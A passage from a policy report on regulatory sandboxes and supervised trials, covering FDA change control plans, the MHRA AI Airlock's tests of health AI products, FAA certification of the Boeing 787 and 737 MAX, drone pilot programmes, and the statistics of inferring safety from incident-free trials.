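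The final report ended the pilot and found that the approach was not practical under existing law, so the FDA would need new powers from Congress. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) notes that at least one expert had warned of this early on. The pilot's clearest finding was therefore about the FDA's legal authority, and a careful legal analysis might have reached it in 2017 without nine companies and five years of work.

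### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after that report, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. A company may submit its device with a change control plan describing the changes it expects to make later. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The statute also lets the FDA require performance standards for the changes, and notification if the device stops working as intended.

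In its final guidance for AI devices, published in December 2024, the FDA asks companies to describe each planned change, set out a protocol for making it, and assess the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination. The protocol should cover the data, the retraining method, the tests and how the company will release the update.

A company might sell software that looks for tumours in lung scans. It knows that hospitals will buy two new models of scanner, so it plans to retrain the software on images from them. The plan might require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours in a set of scans kept out of training, and to do no worse than the old version on the existing scanners. The company may release the new version if it meets both conditions, but not if it does better on the new scanners and worse on the old ones. Using the software to look for heart disease would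 be outside the plan, and the company would have to return to the FDA.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software shows health workers without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to take pictures of the heart. Its maker had included a plan for future modifications, so the FDA was already accepting such plans almost three years before Congress gave it explicit authority. This is a more encouraging precedent than Precertification. Accepting these plans may have been easier because the agency still reviewed the product and only had to decide in advance about a few changes.

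Under a plan of this kind, the regulator makes part of its judgement earlier and relies on the company to run the agreed tests honestly, so the plan doesn't by itself show that the later versions are safe. It also depends on the product having a fixed, stated use, which a general-purpose model does not have.

Britain has experimented with such plans for a product built on a large language model. NHS England's Safe Summarisation drafts the summary that a patient's doctor receives after a hospital stay. Its plan covers changes to the model's instructions, reference data and monitoring, as well as replacing the model itself, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Each change has a defined trigger, required evidence and a person who must approve it. The NHS continuously measures how often the summaries contain invented information or leave information out,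 and the same measures determine whether a change may proceed. The team found that replacing the model could be a major or a minor change, depending partly on whether the new one came from the same family.

### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's counterpart to the FDA, opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to find out where its rules on medical devices fit AI badly. Unlike Utah's agreements with health AI firms, which can exempt the firms from state rules, the Airlock works within existing law. It also keeps its tests separate from decisions about patients' care.

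The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025. It received 36 applications and accepted four products, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). One product, from Philips, used a language model to write the concluding summary of a radiology report. Philips wanted to know whether synthetic data (artificial records that resemble those of patients) could help validate it. The pilot's workshops covered hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), how to explain an AI system's output, and how to monitor products after sale.

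Its published findings are mostly about gaps in the rules. British regulations and guidance do not clearly define how a company may use synthetic data to show that its product complies. If one AI model produces the artificial patients and another marks the answers, both may make the same errors, and the test results will look better than they should. Letting a model look up trusted sources can reduce hallucinations, but existing risk management methods don't fully cover a product that may answer the same question differently each time.

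The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. Only three of the products went through tests with data. Regulators, doctors, companies and other experts discussed the other four in workshops, using hypothetical scenarios.

| Product | Main question | Evidence | Published finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortus, which writes notes of consultations | When does note-taking begin to influence diagnosis? | Tests and workshop | Signs of output beyond the stated purpose in about 39% of real notes without guardrails, 20% with them |
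| Safe Summarisation | Can monitoring control later changes? | Tests and workshop | Yes in principle, but a second AI model's verdict is not enough on its own |
| PANProfiler Colorectal, which examines slides of tumour tissue | Which measures suit it, and when does an update need a new review? | Tests and workshop | A new version performed better with the same purpose and risk, and guidance did not clearly say how to treat it |
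| Numan's weight-loss assistant | When does wellness advice become a medical device? | Workshop | Several low-risk features can together amount to one |
| Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye disease | How can a company monitor a product with few patients? | Workshop | Reliable warning signs are hard to define when the true diagnosis is uncertain |
| DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions | How can monitoring detect worse results on some skin tones? | Workshop | Good average results can hide poor ones for a group |
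| Octopath, which examines slides for cancer | How should a regulator judge software that sees more than a pathologist? | Workshop | It reportedly found 32% more dividing cells, many of which matched biological markers |

The Tortus tests are the most informative, because they compared the same safeguards in two settings. The safeguard that removes invented content worked in both. Another was meant to stop users from manipulating the software into doing things beyond its purpose. It made a significant difference in the laboratory but none in real use, where users were not trying to manipulate the software. A regulator that saw only the laboratory result would have overestimated how useful this safeguard is in ordinary practice. The MHRA reports the fall from 39% to 20% with guardrails active, but does not explain how much each safeguard contributed.

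The companies ran all these tests and analysed the results themselves, as the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* acknowledges. "Real-world" testing in the Airlock uses past or synthetic data and does not measure what happens to patients. The cohort had only one note-taking product, so the MHRA cannot tell whether 39% is typical of such software. These findings are good reasons to ask every maker of note-taking software for similar figures, but they are a poor basis for choosing a permitted maximum.

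The workshops provide weaker evidence about products but may be more useful for writing guidance. In one, participants first gave weight to a product's disclaimers when deciding whether it was a medical device. Once they saw concrete scenarios, they paid much more attention to what the product did. This suggests that a rule based on the wording of claims would be easy to evade. The finding concerns how people apply a rule, so it would matter even if Numan's assistant never went on sale.

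The MHRA drew 31 recommendations from the phase, some for itself and others for manufacturers and the bodies that certify devices. It advised itself to explain when an update counts as significant, write guidance on human oversight and develop legal provisions for change control plans. Draft regulations with such provisions appeared while it was still writing the report, so the published findings can't have prompted them, although staff may already have shared what they had learned. The draft excludes general laboratory diagnostics, and PANProfiler, the product whose two versions had tested the problem most directly, would not qualify.

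The research agency Woodnewton independently evaluated the programme and found that participants liked it. Their most consistent request was for it to produce clearer guidance and policy changes. The Airlock has since received funding for three more years, and the MHRA calls turning its findings into lasting regulatory change a defining challenge for that period.

### From the Airlock to the national commission

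The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework. In October it was already passing the AI Airlock pilot's results to the commission, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). In 2026 the commission published the evidence it had gathered, including a chapter on the pilot's findings on synthetic data, hallucinations, explanations and monitoring.

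The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It recommended authorising new AI models in stages, with close supervision at first and wider use if they perform well. Checks on a device would continue after approval, throughout its working life, and manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators would share responsibility for its safe use. The Commission also wants sandboxes to be used more and legal mechanisms to be created for authorising planned changes, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

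These proposals fit the Airlock's findings well, especially the difference between laboratory and real use in the Tortus tests. But the Commission had also heard from more than 12,000 people, and 65% of those who answered its call for evidence wanted more monitoring after sale, so it could have made the same recommendations without any sandbox. The MHRA's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes the public engagement at length and does not mention the Airlock. The government has promised a formal response but has not yet committed to any of the recommendations.

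Under MHRA guidance, HTN reports, note-taking products intended solely to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current framework. Classification depends on what the maker intends the product to do. In the Airlock, Tortus's software showed signs of going beyond its intended purpose in a fifth of real notes, even with its guardrails on. The MHRA may have good reasons for its approach, since a clinician is supposed to check each note and regulating every such tool would be costly. But workshop participants had warned that clinicians may check less carefully as they come to trust a product, which would make its intended use a less reliable guide to the risk.

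## How does aviation turn supervised testing into rules?

Like a new drug, a new airliner needs a regulator's approval before anyone can use it commercially. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which applies only to that design. But new aircraft often have features that existing rules don't cover. The FAA then writes binding requirements for that one design, and it later extends some of them to all manufacturers. With drones, it has instead begun by letting some operators depart from the rules, hoping to learn from their flights what new rules should require.

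### How the FAA certifies a design

The manufacturer and the FAA first settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. For a large airliner, most of these requirements come from general airworthiness standards on matters such as wing strength and the effects of an engine failure. The manufacturer then writes a certification plan, which the FAA must approve. The plan sets out how the company will show that the design meets each requirement, whether by calculation or by laboratory, ground or flight tests, and which design data it will hand over.

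Before an official test, inspectors carry out a conformity check, comparing the part or aircraft with the design drawings. If the two differ, the test is poor evidence about the design. The company's pilots fly the aircraft first, and FAA pilots then fly some of the tests.

The FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, describes this arrangement in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Since 2005 the FAA has been able to authorise a whole company to review tests and reports on its behalf. Boeing gained this status in 2009. Its authorised employees can find that a design meets a requirement, though only the FAA can issue the type certificate. These engineers know the aircraft far better than a government office could, but they work for the company that wants the approval.

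### Rules for a single design

If a design has a "novel" or "unusual" feature that the general standards do not adequately cover, the FAA issues special conditions, which must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing standards. FAA engineers describe the gap in an issue paper, develop the conditions with the manufacturer's participation, and publish them for comment. The final conditions become part of the certification basis for that design.

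Boeing applied for a type certificate for its 787 in March 2003. The following year it told the FAA that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries as the main battery and to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity on the ground. No large airliner yet had permanently installed rechargeable lithium-ion batteries. The FAA knew they were more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat keeps raising its temperature. It had little experience of them in commercial aviation, so it drew on the problems that makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles had encountered.

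The nine special conditions took effect in November 2007, and one required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The FAA wrote this rule about thermal runaway almost four years before it certified the aircraft, mostly on evidence from other industries. Boeing then had to show through tests that its batteries complied.

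Special conditions can become general rules when several manufacturers adopt the same feature. The FAA also wrote special conditions for the security of the 787's computer networks, and then similar ones for other aircraft. In August 2024 it proposed general cybersecurity standards for large aeroplanes, engines and propellers, so that it would no longer have to write special conditions for each design. By then different companies had met much the same requirements, which is good evidence that companies can comply with a general rule. It is weaker evidence that the rule prevents accidents, because a successful cyber attack on an airliner's controls would be very rare even without it.

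### One failure in a billion hours

Under the general standards, each failure that would normally destroy an aircraft and kill many of the people on board should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. For a hazardous failure, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is once in 10 million flight hours.

The figure of a billion comes from accident records and a rough assumption. When authorities developed the target, airliners had a serious accident about once in every million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. New designs were to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. The authorities then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that about 100 different system failures could destroy an airliner. Dividing the risk equally among them allows each failure to occur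 once in a billion hours.

No flight test could demonstrate such a rate. Even 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore combine tests with a safety analysis. Engineers work out what would happen if each part failed. They also start with each possible disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, using a diagram called a fault tree.

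For example, suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if three separate hydraulic systems fail, and each fails once in 1,000 flight hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three occur in the same hour is one in a billion. Engineers can measure a failure rate of one in 1,000 in a laboratory, then multiply to get the combined rate. But the failures may not be independent. In 1989 an engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems, and more than 100 people died in the crash landing.

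### The batteries of the Boeing 787

On 7 January 2013, a mechanic found smoke and flames coming from the auxiliary power unit's battery on a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. The passengers and crew had already left the plane after its flight from Tokyo. One of the battery's eight cells had short-circuited internally and gone into thermal runaway, followed by the other seven. Nine days later, a battery of the same model, used as the main battery on another 787, failed during a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

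Boeing had estimated that a cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke, about once in 10 million flight hours. There had been two such events by the time the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, when Boeing's estimate implied about 0.005. If the estimate had been right and the events independent, the chance of two or more would have been about one in 74,000. Even if the estimate applied to each of an aircraft's two batteries separately, the expected number would still be only about 0.01. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three events in less than 250,000 hours.

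The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had more than 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, none of which had failed, and it used a statistical method to estimate a failure rate from that record. The NTSB considered this method normal for parts that work under similar conditions. But it found no documented comparison between the industrial cells' conditions and those on an aircraft, which include repeated changes of altitude. A record without failures, however long, supports only a limited claim about the failure rate, and this record also came from industrial use rather than flight.

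Boeing's more serious mistake was to assume that an internal short circuit would produce only smoke, and only from a single cell. It had classified a battery fire as catastrophic and smoke without fire as hazardous. It believed that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it designed the protections against overcharging to meet the one-in-a-billion target. For an internal short circuit, it considered one in 10 million enough. As a result, the estimated failure rate looked roughly acceptable, and nobody analysed what would happen if the heat spread to all eight cells.

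The assumption relied heavily on a single test in November 2006. GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, and the neighbouring cells became warmer but did not vent. After the two incidents in 2013, American and Japanese investigators repeated the test under other conditions.

| Nail test | Temperature | Battery case | Did thermal runaway spread? |
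|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | That of the equipment bay in flight, about 10–15°C | Not grounded | No |
| NTSB and Underwriters Laboratories | 70°C, the battery's permitted maximum | Not grounded | Yes, to all cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | Not grounded | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 30°C | Grounded, as in the aircraft | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | 70°C | Grounded, as in the aircraft | Yes |

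With so few batteries, chance may explain some of the differences, but the results suggest that both heat and grounding matter. GS Yuasa had run its nail test once, on a cool, ungrounded preproduction battery that differed from the final design. A conformity check is meant to catch such differences, but the nail test was a development test that the FAA had not required. Boeing still relied on the result in the safety assessment it submitted for certification.

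The special conditions were reasonable, and the requirement to prevent uncontrolled increases in temperature covered what happened in Boston. But according to the NTSB, Boeing and FAA representatives testified that they had taken this requirement to apply only to failures that vented with both smoke and fire. The certification documents also did not link each special condition to the assumptions and tests meant to show compliance. If they had, reviewers would probably have noticed that no certification test forced a cell into thermal runaway. Boeing's authorised employees and FAA engineers both reviewed the safety assessment and missed the problem, so delegation can't be the whole explanation.

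The FAA grounded US-operated 787s in January 2013. In April it ordered airlines to install a redesigned battery inside a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to protect the aircraft even if the whole battery fails, so its value depends much less on correctly estimating how often batteries fail. When a cell vented in another Japan Airlines 787 in January 2014, the aircraft did not catch fire.

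The FAA also began working with an industry committee to revise the general standard for lithium batteries in aircraft, so that manufacturers would have to force one cell into thermal runaway and observe the others. Until the revision was ready, it planned to use issue papers to specify acceptable methods for each new applicant. This is a fairly clear route from evidence about one product to a requirement for all. Unfortunately, the evidence came after the FAA had approved the design, from failures in service and the tests that followed.

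### The 737 MAX and what the FAA did not know

The FAA knew that the 787's batteries were new and wrote rules for them. But some FAA officials did not know how an important system worked on the 737 MAX, a later Boeing airliner.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

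Boeing first designed MCAS to operate only at high speed and to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. After flight tests in 2016, it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened in 2019, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Without one, the FAA could not independently judge whether Boeing had proposed the right tests.

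One test that Boeing did run had a similar fault to the nail test. Boeing made the nose go down in a simulator to see how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but it left out the several alarms that a false sensor reading also sets off. The pilots' performance was therefore a poor guide to how the crews in Indonesia and Ethiopia would respond. An official who saw only the results had little reason to ask for a better test, but one who understood how the sensor, alarms and software interacted could have done so.

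The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about a design, including any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. Manufacturers that knowingly fail to do so face civil penalties. The Act also bars the FAA from delegating approval of a critical design feature until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will use it. These are process rules in Casper and colleagues' sense, since they govern what a company must reveal and who must examine it. The case for them came from two crashes and the investigations that followed, much as the case for American medicines law came from drug disasters.

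### The drone pilots

President Trump ordered a three-year test of drones, the Integration Pilot Program, in October 2017. At the time, companies could fly small drones only by day, within the pilot's sight and not directly over people, unless the FAA granted a waiver. The FAA chose ten state, local and tribal governments to take part, each working with private companies. One of the ten, a mosquito control district in Florida, withdrew for lack of money.

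The FAA gave participants waivers to fly at night, over people or beyond the pilot's sight. It also exempted delivery companies from some airline rules, which contained no provisions for drones, and gave two of these companies the first air carrier certificates for drone delivery. The FAA (2021) reported that participants had made more than 21,000 flights by October 2020 without injuring anyone or damaging property.

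Some of the benefits were large. Drones at a hospital campus in North Carolina cut the average delivery time for medical specimens from an hour to three minutes. In Chula Vista, California, police drones that arrived first at an emergency took 110 seconds on average, compared with six minutes for the most urgent calls without drones, although the two figures may not cover comparable calls. Such results explain why people want more drone flights, but writing a safety rule requires different data, above all on how often drones fail or come too close to other aircraft.

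The pilot program also could provide less evidence about changing the rules than its flight total suggests. In 2019, 62% of the flights took place under the existing small-drone rules without a waiver, and only 29% included advanced operations such as flying over people or beyond the pilot's sight. A Kansas team flew just over 150 miles beyond the pilot's sight while inspecting power lines, which is useful experience but a small basis for a national rule.

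The most useful result was that no participant found a complete solution for flying beyond the pilot's sight, because the radar and onboard systems for detecting other aircraft cost too much for large-scale use. The FAA also concluded that it could not keep approving such flights one by one as demand grew. These findings come closer to supporting a rule than the clean safety record does, because different operators met the same obstacles in different places. They resemble what the FCA learned from sandbox firms that could not meet its entry requirements.

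After the pilot ended, an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG, 2022) found that the results had not fully met the expectations of industry and participants, and that problems with planning, data requirements and the FAA's organisation had hindered the programme. According to HSToday, the FAA replied that the programme had been exploratory. That is a fair description of a first attempt with a new technology, but the FAA also acknowledged that more focused data collection would have helped it make policy.

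A successor programme, BEYOND, has eight government participants and concentrates on flights beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA grants operators relief from the rules on condition that they submit regular flight reports. Its approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, according to DRONELIFE's (2025) summary of a June 2025 audit by the Inspector General.

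It was still unclear how the data affected the rules. The 2025 audit recommended that the FAA check its programme data for accuracy and tell participants how it was using their flight data to inform policy, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The FAA agreed. In 2022 the Inspector General had also recommended that the FAA review a separate drone traffic management pilot to see whether its results could inform rule-making, according to Unmanned Airspace's *OIG report on FAA UTM implementation*.

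### From drone flights to drone rules

In January 2021 the FAA published a rule that allows some drone flights over people and at night without a waiver. It had proposed the rule in February 2019, nine months after choosing the pilot program's participants, so the program can't have supplied much of the original reasoning. The program may have influenced the final version, for example by showing that parachutes can reduce the risk to people below.

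The pilot was also unlikely to produce the evidence needed to set the central limits. For one category of drone, an impact must not injure a person more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, roughly that of a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. To set such a limit, the FAA needed research on impacts and injuries, because even thousands of flights provide no data on how badly a falling drone would hurt someone if no drone hits anyone.

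On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would replace most case-by-case approvals with common standards for operators, drones and the services that keep drones apart. This follows the pilot program's main recommendation, to move from waivers to permanent rules. An advisory committee with many members from the drone industry had also recommended a new set of rules in 2022.

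The most contested part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. Drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the original comments addressed this issue, and that the FAA reopened the comment period until 11 February 2026 to ask about it and about cheaper tracking devices.

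The pilot program found that it was expensive for drones to detect other aircraft. Drone companies could pay for better detection, or private pilots could buy transmitters that announce where their aircraft are, making them easier for drones to avoid. Further flights could show how well each option prevents collisions and what it costs, but the FAA would still have to decide how to divide the burden between drone companies and private pilots.

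The president ordered the FAA to publish the final rule by 1 February 2026, but it missed that deadline. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay partly to a government shutdown and the extra comment period. A Transportation Department official told an industry event that the department also took time to avoid locking itself into a technology that might soon be out of date. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July. The law required the FAA to issue the rule by 7 December 2026, but AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House was still reviewing it shortly before that date.

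## When can a small supervised trial support a general rule?

Participants in the FAA's drone pilot made more than 21,000 flights without injuring anyone. Whether that record supports a general rule allowing such flights depends partly on how much risk it rules out and whether the firms and conditions in the test resemble those the rule will cover. It also depends on whether somebody has access to the results and the power to act on them.

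### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each use of a product causes harm with the same unknown probability p, and that the outcome of one use does not affect the next. The chance that a single trial causes no harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n trials all cause none is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the largest p that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually set that chance at 5%:

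(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a case of the formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives for small trials of new treatments. Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the original equation instead gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this simpler formula to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. It works well when n is more than about 30.

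After 300 trials without harm, the upper limit on p is therefore about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, about one in 20 series of 300 trials would be free of harm by luck. The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. The limit also does not guarantee that at most three of the next 300 trials will cause harm, since at a rate of 1% more than three would do so about a third of the time. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises a similar misuse of the formula to predict future events.

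For the drone trial, the upper limit on the injury rate is 3/21,000, or one injury per 7,000 flights. At that rate, a delivery company making 10,000 flights a day would injure more than one person a day on average. The true rate is probably much lower, but the flight record alone can't exclude one this high.

To demonstrate aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, a fleet would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) makes the same point about self-driving cars.

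A general rule also applies to groups that a trial may have barely included. If 30 of the 300 trials involved customers over 75, and none of those customers came to harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm for that age group is about 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, recommends calculating such limits separately by age and sex.

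Regulators can improve on the 3/n upper limit by using what they already know, such as how similar products have performed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An official who treats the upper limit as the expected rate in a later calculation may ban something useful. But prior knowledge has to come from comparable conditions. The 787's battery maker had a clean record in industrial use, which was a poor guide to how its cells would behave in flight.

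### When one failure makes another likelier

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is often doubtful for software. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures tend to cluster. A self-driving car may meet a sudden change in conditions and make several mistakes in a row. An error can also corrupt a program's internal state, making later failures more likely.

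Suppose 30 customers each consult an automated financial adviser ten times. If the quality of the advice depends entirely on the customer's circumstances, each customer's ten answers will be either all good or all bad. The 300 answers then contain no more information than one answer per customer. If all of them are good, the trial supports an upper bound of about 10% on the share of customers who get bad advice, rather than the 1% that 300 independent answers would support.

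Salako and Zhao find that, in some situations, an assessor should have less confidence in a system that never failed during testing than in one that failed a few times. An extreme case is software that rarely starts to fail but then keeps failing for a very long time. A long run of successes may only mean that the test began while the software was working. A few isolated failures, each followed by a recovery, would at least show that the software doesn't behave this way. But they also find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, so an assessor should look for reasons why failures might cluster rather than dismiss every long test.

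### Volunteers, supervision and short tests

More trials make luck less important, but they don't correct for a trial that differs systematically from ordinary use.

Firms that volunteer for a sandbox differ from other firms. Hilary Allen points out in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that regulators learn nothing from a sandbox about firms whose products already comply with the law, or about firms that claim the law doesn't apply to them. The firms that deny being covered may be the ones a new rule most needs to reach. It isn't clear which way self-selection biases the results, because careful firms may be more willing to invite a regulator in, but firms that could not operate legally without an exemption also have a strong reason to apply.

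Firms also have reasons to behave better under supervision. A firm that knows the regulator will read its reports may, in good faith, assign its best staff to the test, answer complaints quickly and turn away risky customers. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of customers get unsuitable advice during the test, and 4% do after the firm has grown and supervision has ended. A regulator that relied on the first figure might decide that no rule was necessary. To measure the difference, it would have to keep checking the same firms after the test, preferably without warning.

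Short tests miss slow harms, however many people take part. If a six-month test offers five-year loans, most of the borrowers who eventually default will do so after it ends. Adding 10,000 borrowers would only give a more precise figure for early defaults. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises anyone reading a claim that no harm occurred to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long.

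Some harms also occur without the product. In *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had liver problems, the upper limit on the rate would be 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases from other causes, so they included a comparison group of similar size. Most sandbox tests have no comparison group, so a regulator that sees a few customers lose money can't easily tell whether the product caused the losses.

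### Allen's critique and a partial reply

Besides objecting to the choice of participants in sandboxes, Allen worries about regulatory capture, in which a regulator puts the industry's interests ahead of the public's. Even without corruption, officials who get most of their information from a firm may gradually adopt its views, especially if the technology is complex and they have few experts of their own. In a sandbox, officials have also selected the firm and are partly responsible for its success, so they may become "cheerleaders" for it.

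This could also make regulators reluctant to share what they learn, since unfavourable findings would hurt firms they see as their own. Allen recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies failed to discuss risks that crossed their areas of responsibility. An international network later tried to run sandbox tests across borders with 23 regulators. Of 38 applications, nine passed assessment, and only two firms reached live testing. These low numbers are weak evidence that regulators withhold information, because firms also had to meet each country's separate requirements.

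Allen's best evidence of capture comes from Canada, where the legal scholar Doug Sarro studied sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. When the sandbox terms expired, the firms still could not comply with securities law. Regulators let the exemptions continue rather than enforce the law, which would effectively have closed the businesses. Allen is not surprised, since a firm with many customers and employees is harder to rein in. If she is right, the trial changed the rules without showing that the new ones protected anyone. A rule change after a test is therefore poor evidence that the test justified the change.

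Defenders of sandboxes can accept much of this criticism and still value them for finding unclear rules and unforeseen problems. Officials need many trials to estimate how often a product causes harm, but one product that existing guidance doesn't cover is enough to show that the guidance has a gap. In the MHRA's Airlock, the updated version of PANProfiler exposed such a gap, which would exist even if the product's maker were an unusual company.

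The formula for a clean record also gives the chance that at least one of n firms will encounter a problem, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is now the share of firms that have it. If one firm in five has the problem, a random sample of ten firms has an 89% chance of including at least one that does. If one firm in 100 has it, the chance is less than 10%. Sandbox participants are not a random sample, so these figures are only a rough guide, but a small cohort is much better at finding common obstacles than at ruling out rare dangers.

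Allen replies that regulators could learn the same things by talking to firms, without relaxing any rules. She cites a 2019 report for the United Nations and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which found that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. The Airlock partly supports her, since it suspended no laws and examined four of its seven second-phase products only in workshops. But in the Tortus tests, a safeguard that worked in the laboratory made no significant difference in real notes, and talking to the company is unlikely to have revealed that. Regulators can probably discover that a rule is ambiguous by talking to firms, but they need trials, though not necessarily exemptions, when the answer depends on how a product performs or how people use it.

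### The weakest necessary evidence

A trial can provide excellent evidence on several points and still not support the conclusion that officials want to draw. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a procedure for such cases. An assessor first states the claim, then lists every kind of evidence that the argument for it requires. The assessor grades each kind as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and counts unclear evidence as absent. The claim's grade can't be higher than the lowest grade on the list.

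One of their examples is software that detects attacks on industrial control systems. Researchers test it on a small water-treatment plant with real controllers, where they can observe everything, contain the attacks and reproduce realistic network traffic. The test is rated strong on all three. To conclude that the software would protect a different plant, an assessor also needs evidence that the attacks resemble those the other plant would face and that results carry over between the plants. Both are weak in this example, so that claim is weak, although the claim that the software detected these attacks on this plant could still be strong.

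Under this rule, better evidence on a strong point doesn't compensate for a weak one. Another 21,000 drone flights without an accident would not have helped the FAA set a limit on the force of an impact. The FDA's evidence on diabetes drugs was much better, but it was weakest on whether results for existing kinds of drug would hold for new kinds.

Engineers can sometimes compensate for a weak point by adding a safeguard, as Boeing did when it enclosed the 787's battery in steel, but they then need evidence that the safeguard works.

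Singh and colleagues caution that their grades are not probabilities of safety, and that strong grades throughout don't prove a claim, because separately tested parts can interact. Competent assessors may also disagree about what evidence is necessary. If only the lowest grade is reported, a claim with one weak point gets the same result as a claim with five. Singh and colleagues keep the full list of grades for this reason, and a regulator should publish it too.

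### Which arrangements led to new rules?

Even a good trial changes nothing if the regulator can't use the results. The table compares the main arrangements in finance, medicine and aviation.

| | Finance | Drugs | Medical software | Aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary entry; an Act of Parliament for the securities sandbox | Compulsory trials | Voluntary pilots | Compulsory certification | Voluntary pilot ordered by the president |
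| Depth of access | Test plans, supervision and firms' reports | All animal and human data | Company appraisals, or companies' own test results | Design data and test flights, with much checking delegated | Operators' flight data |
| Length of test | Six months; about four years for securities | Usually years | About a year per Airlock phase; five years for Precertification | About eight years for the 787 | Three years |
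| Limit on exposure | Caps on customers or volumes | Small trials before large ones | Tests kept apart from patient care | No commercial flights before approval | Chosen sites and waiver conditions |
| Relief from rules | Waivers, lighter authorisation and modified law | Use of an unapproved drug, in trials only | None in the Airlock | None; special conditions add requirements | Waivers and exemptions |
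| Publication | The Treasury must report to Parliament on the securities sandbox | Companies must post summary results of most later trials | Both regulators published reports | The FAA publishes special conditions for comment | The FAA published summary results |
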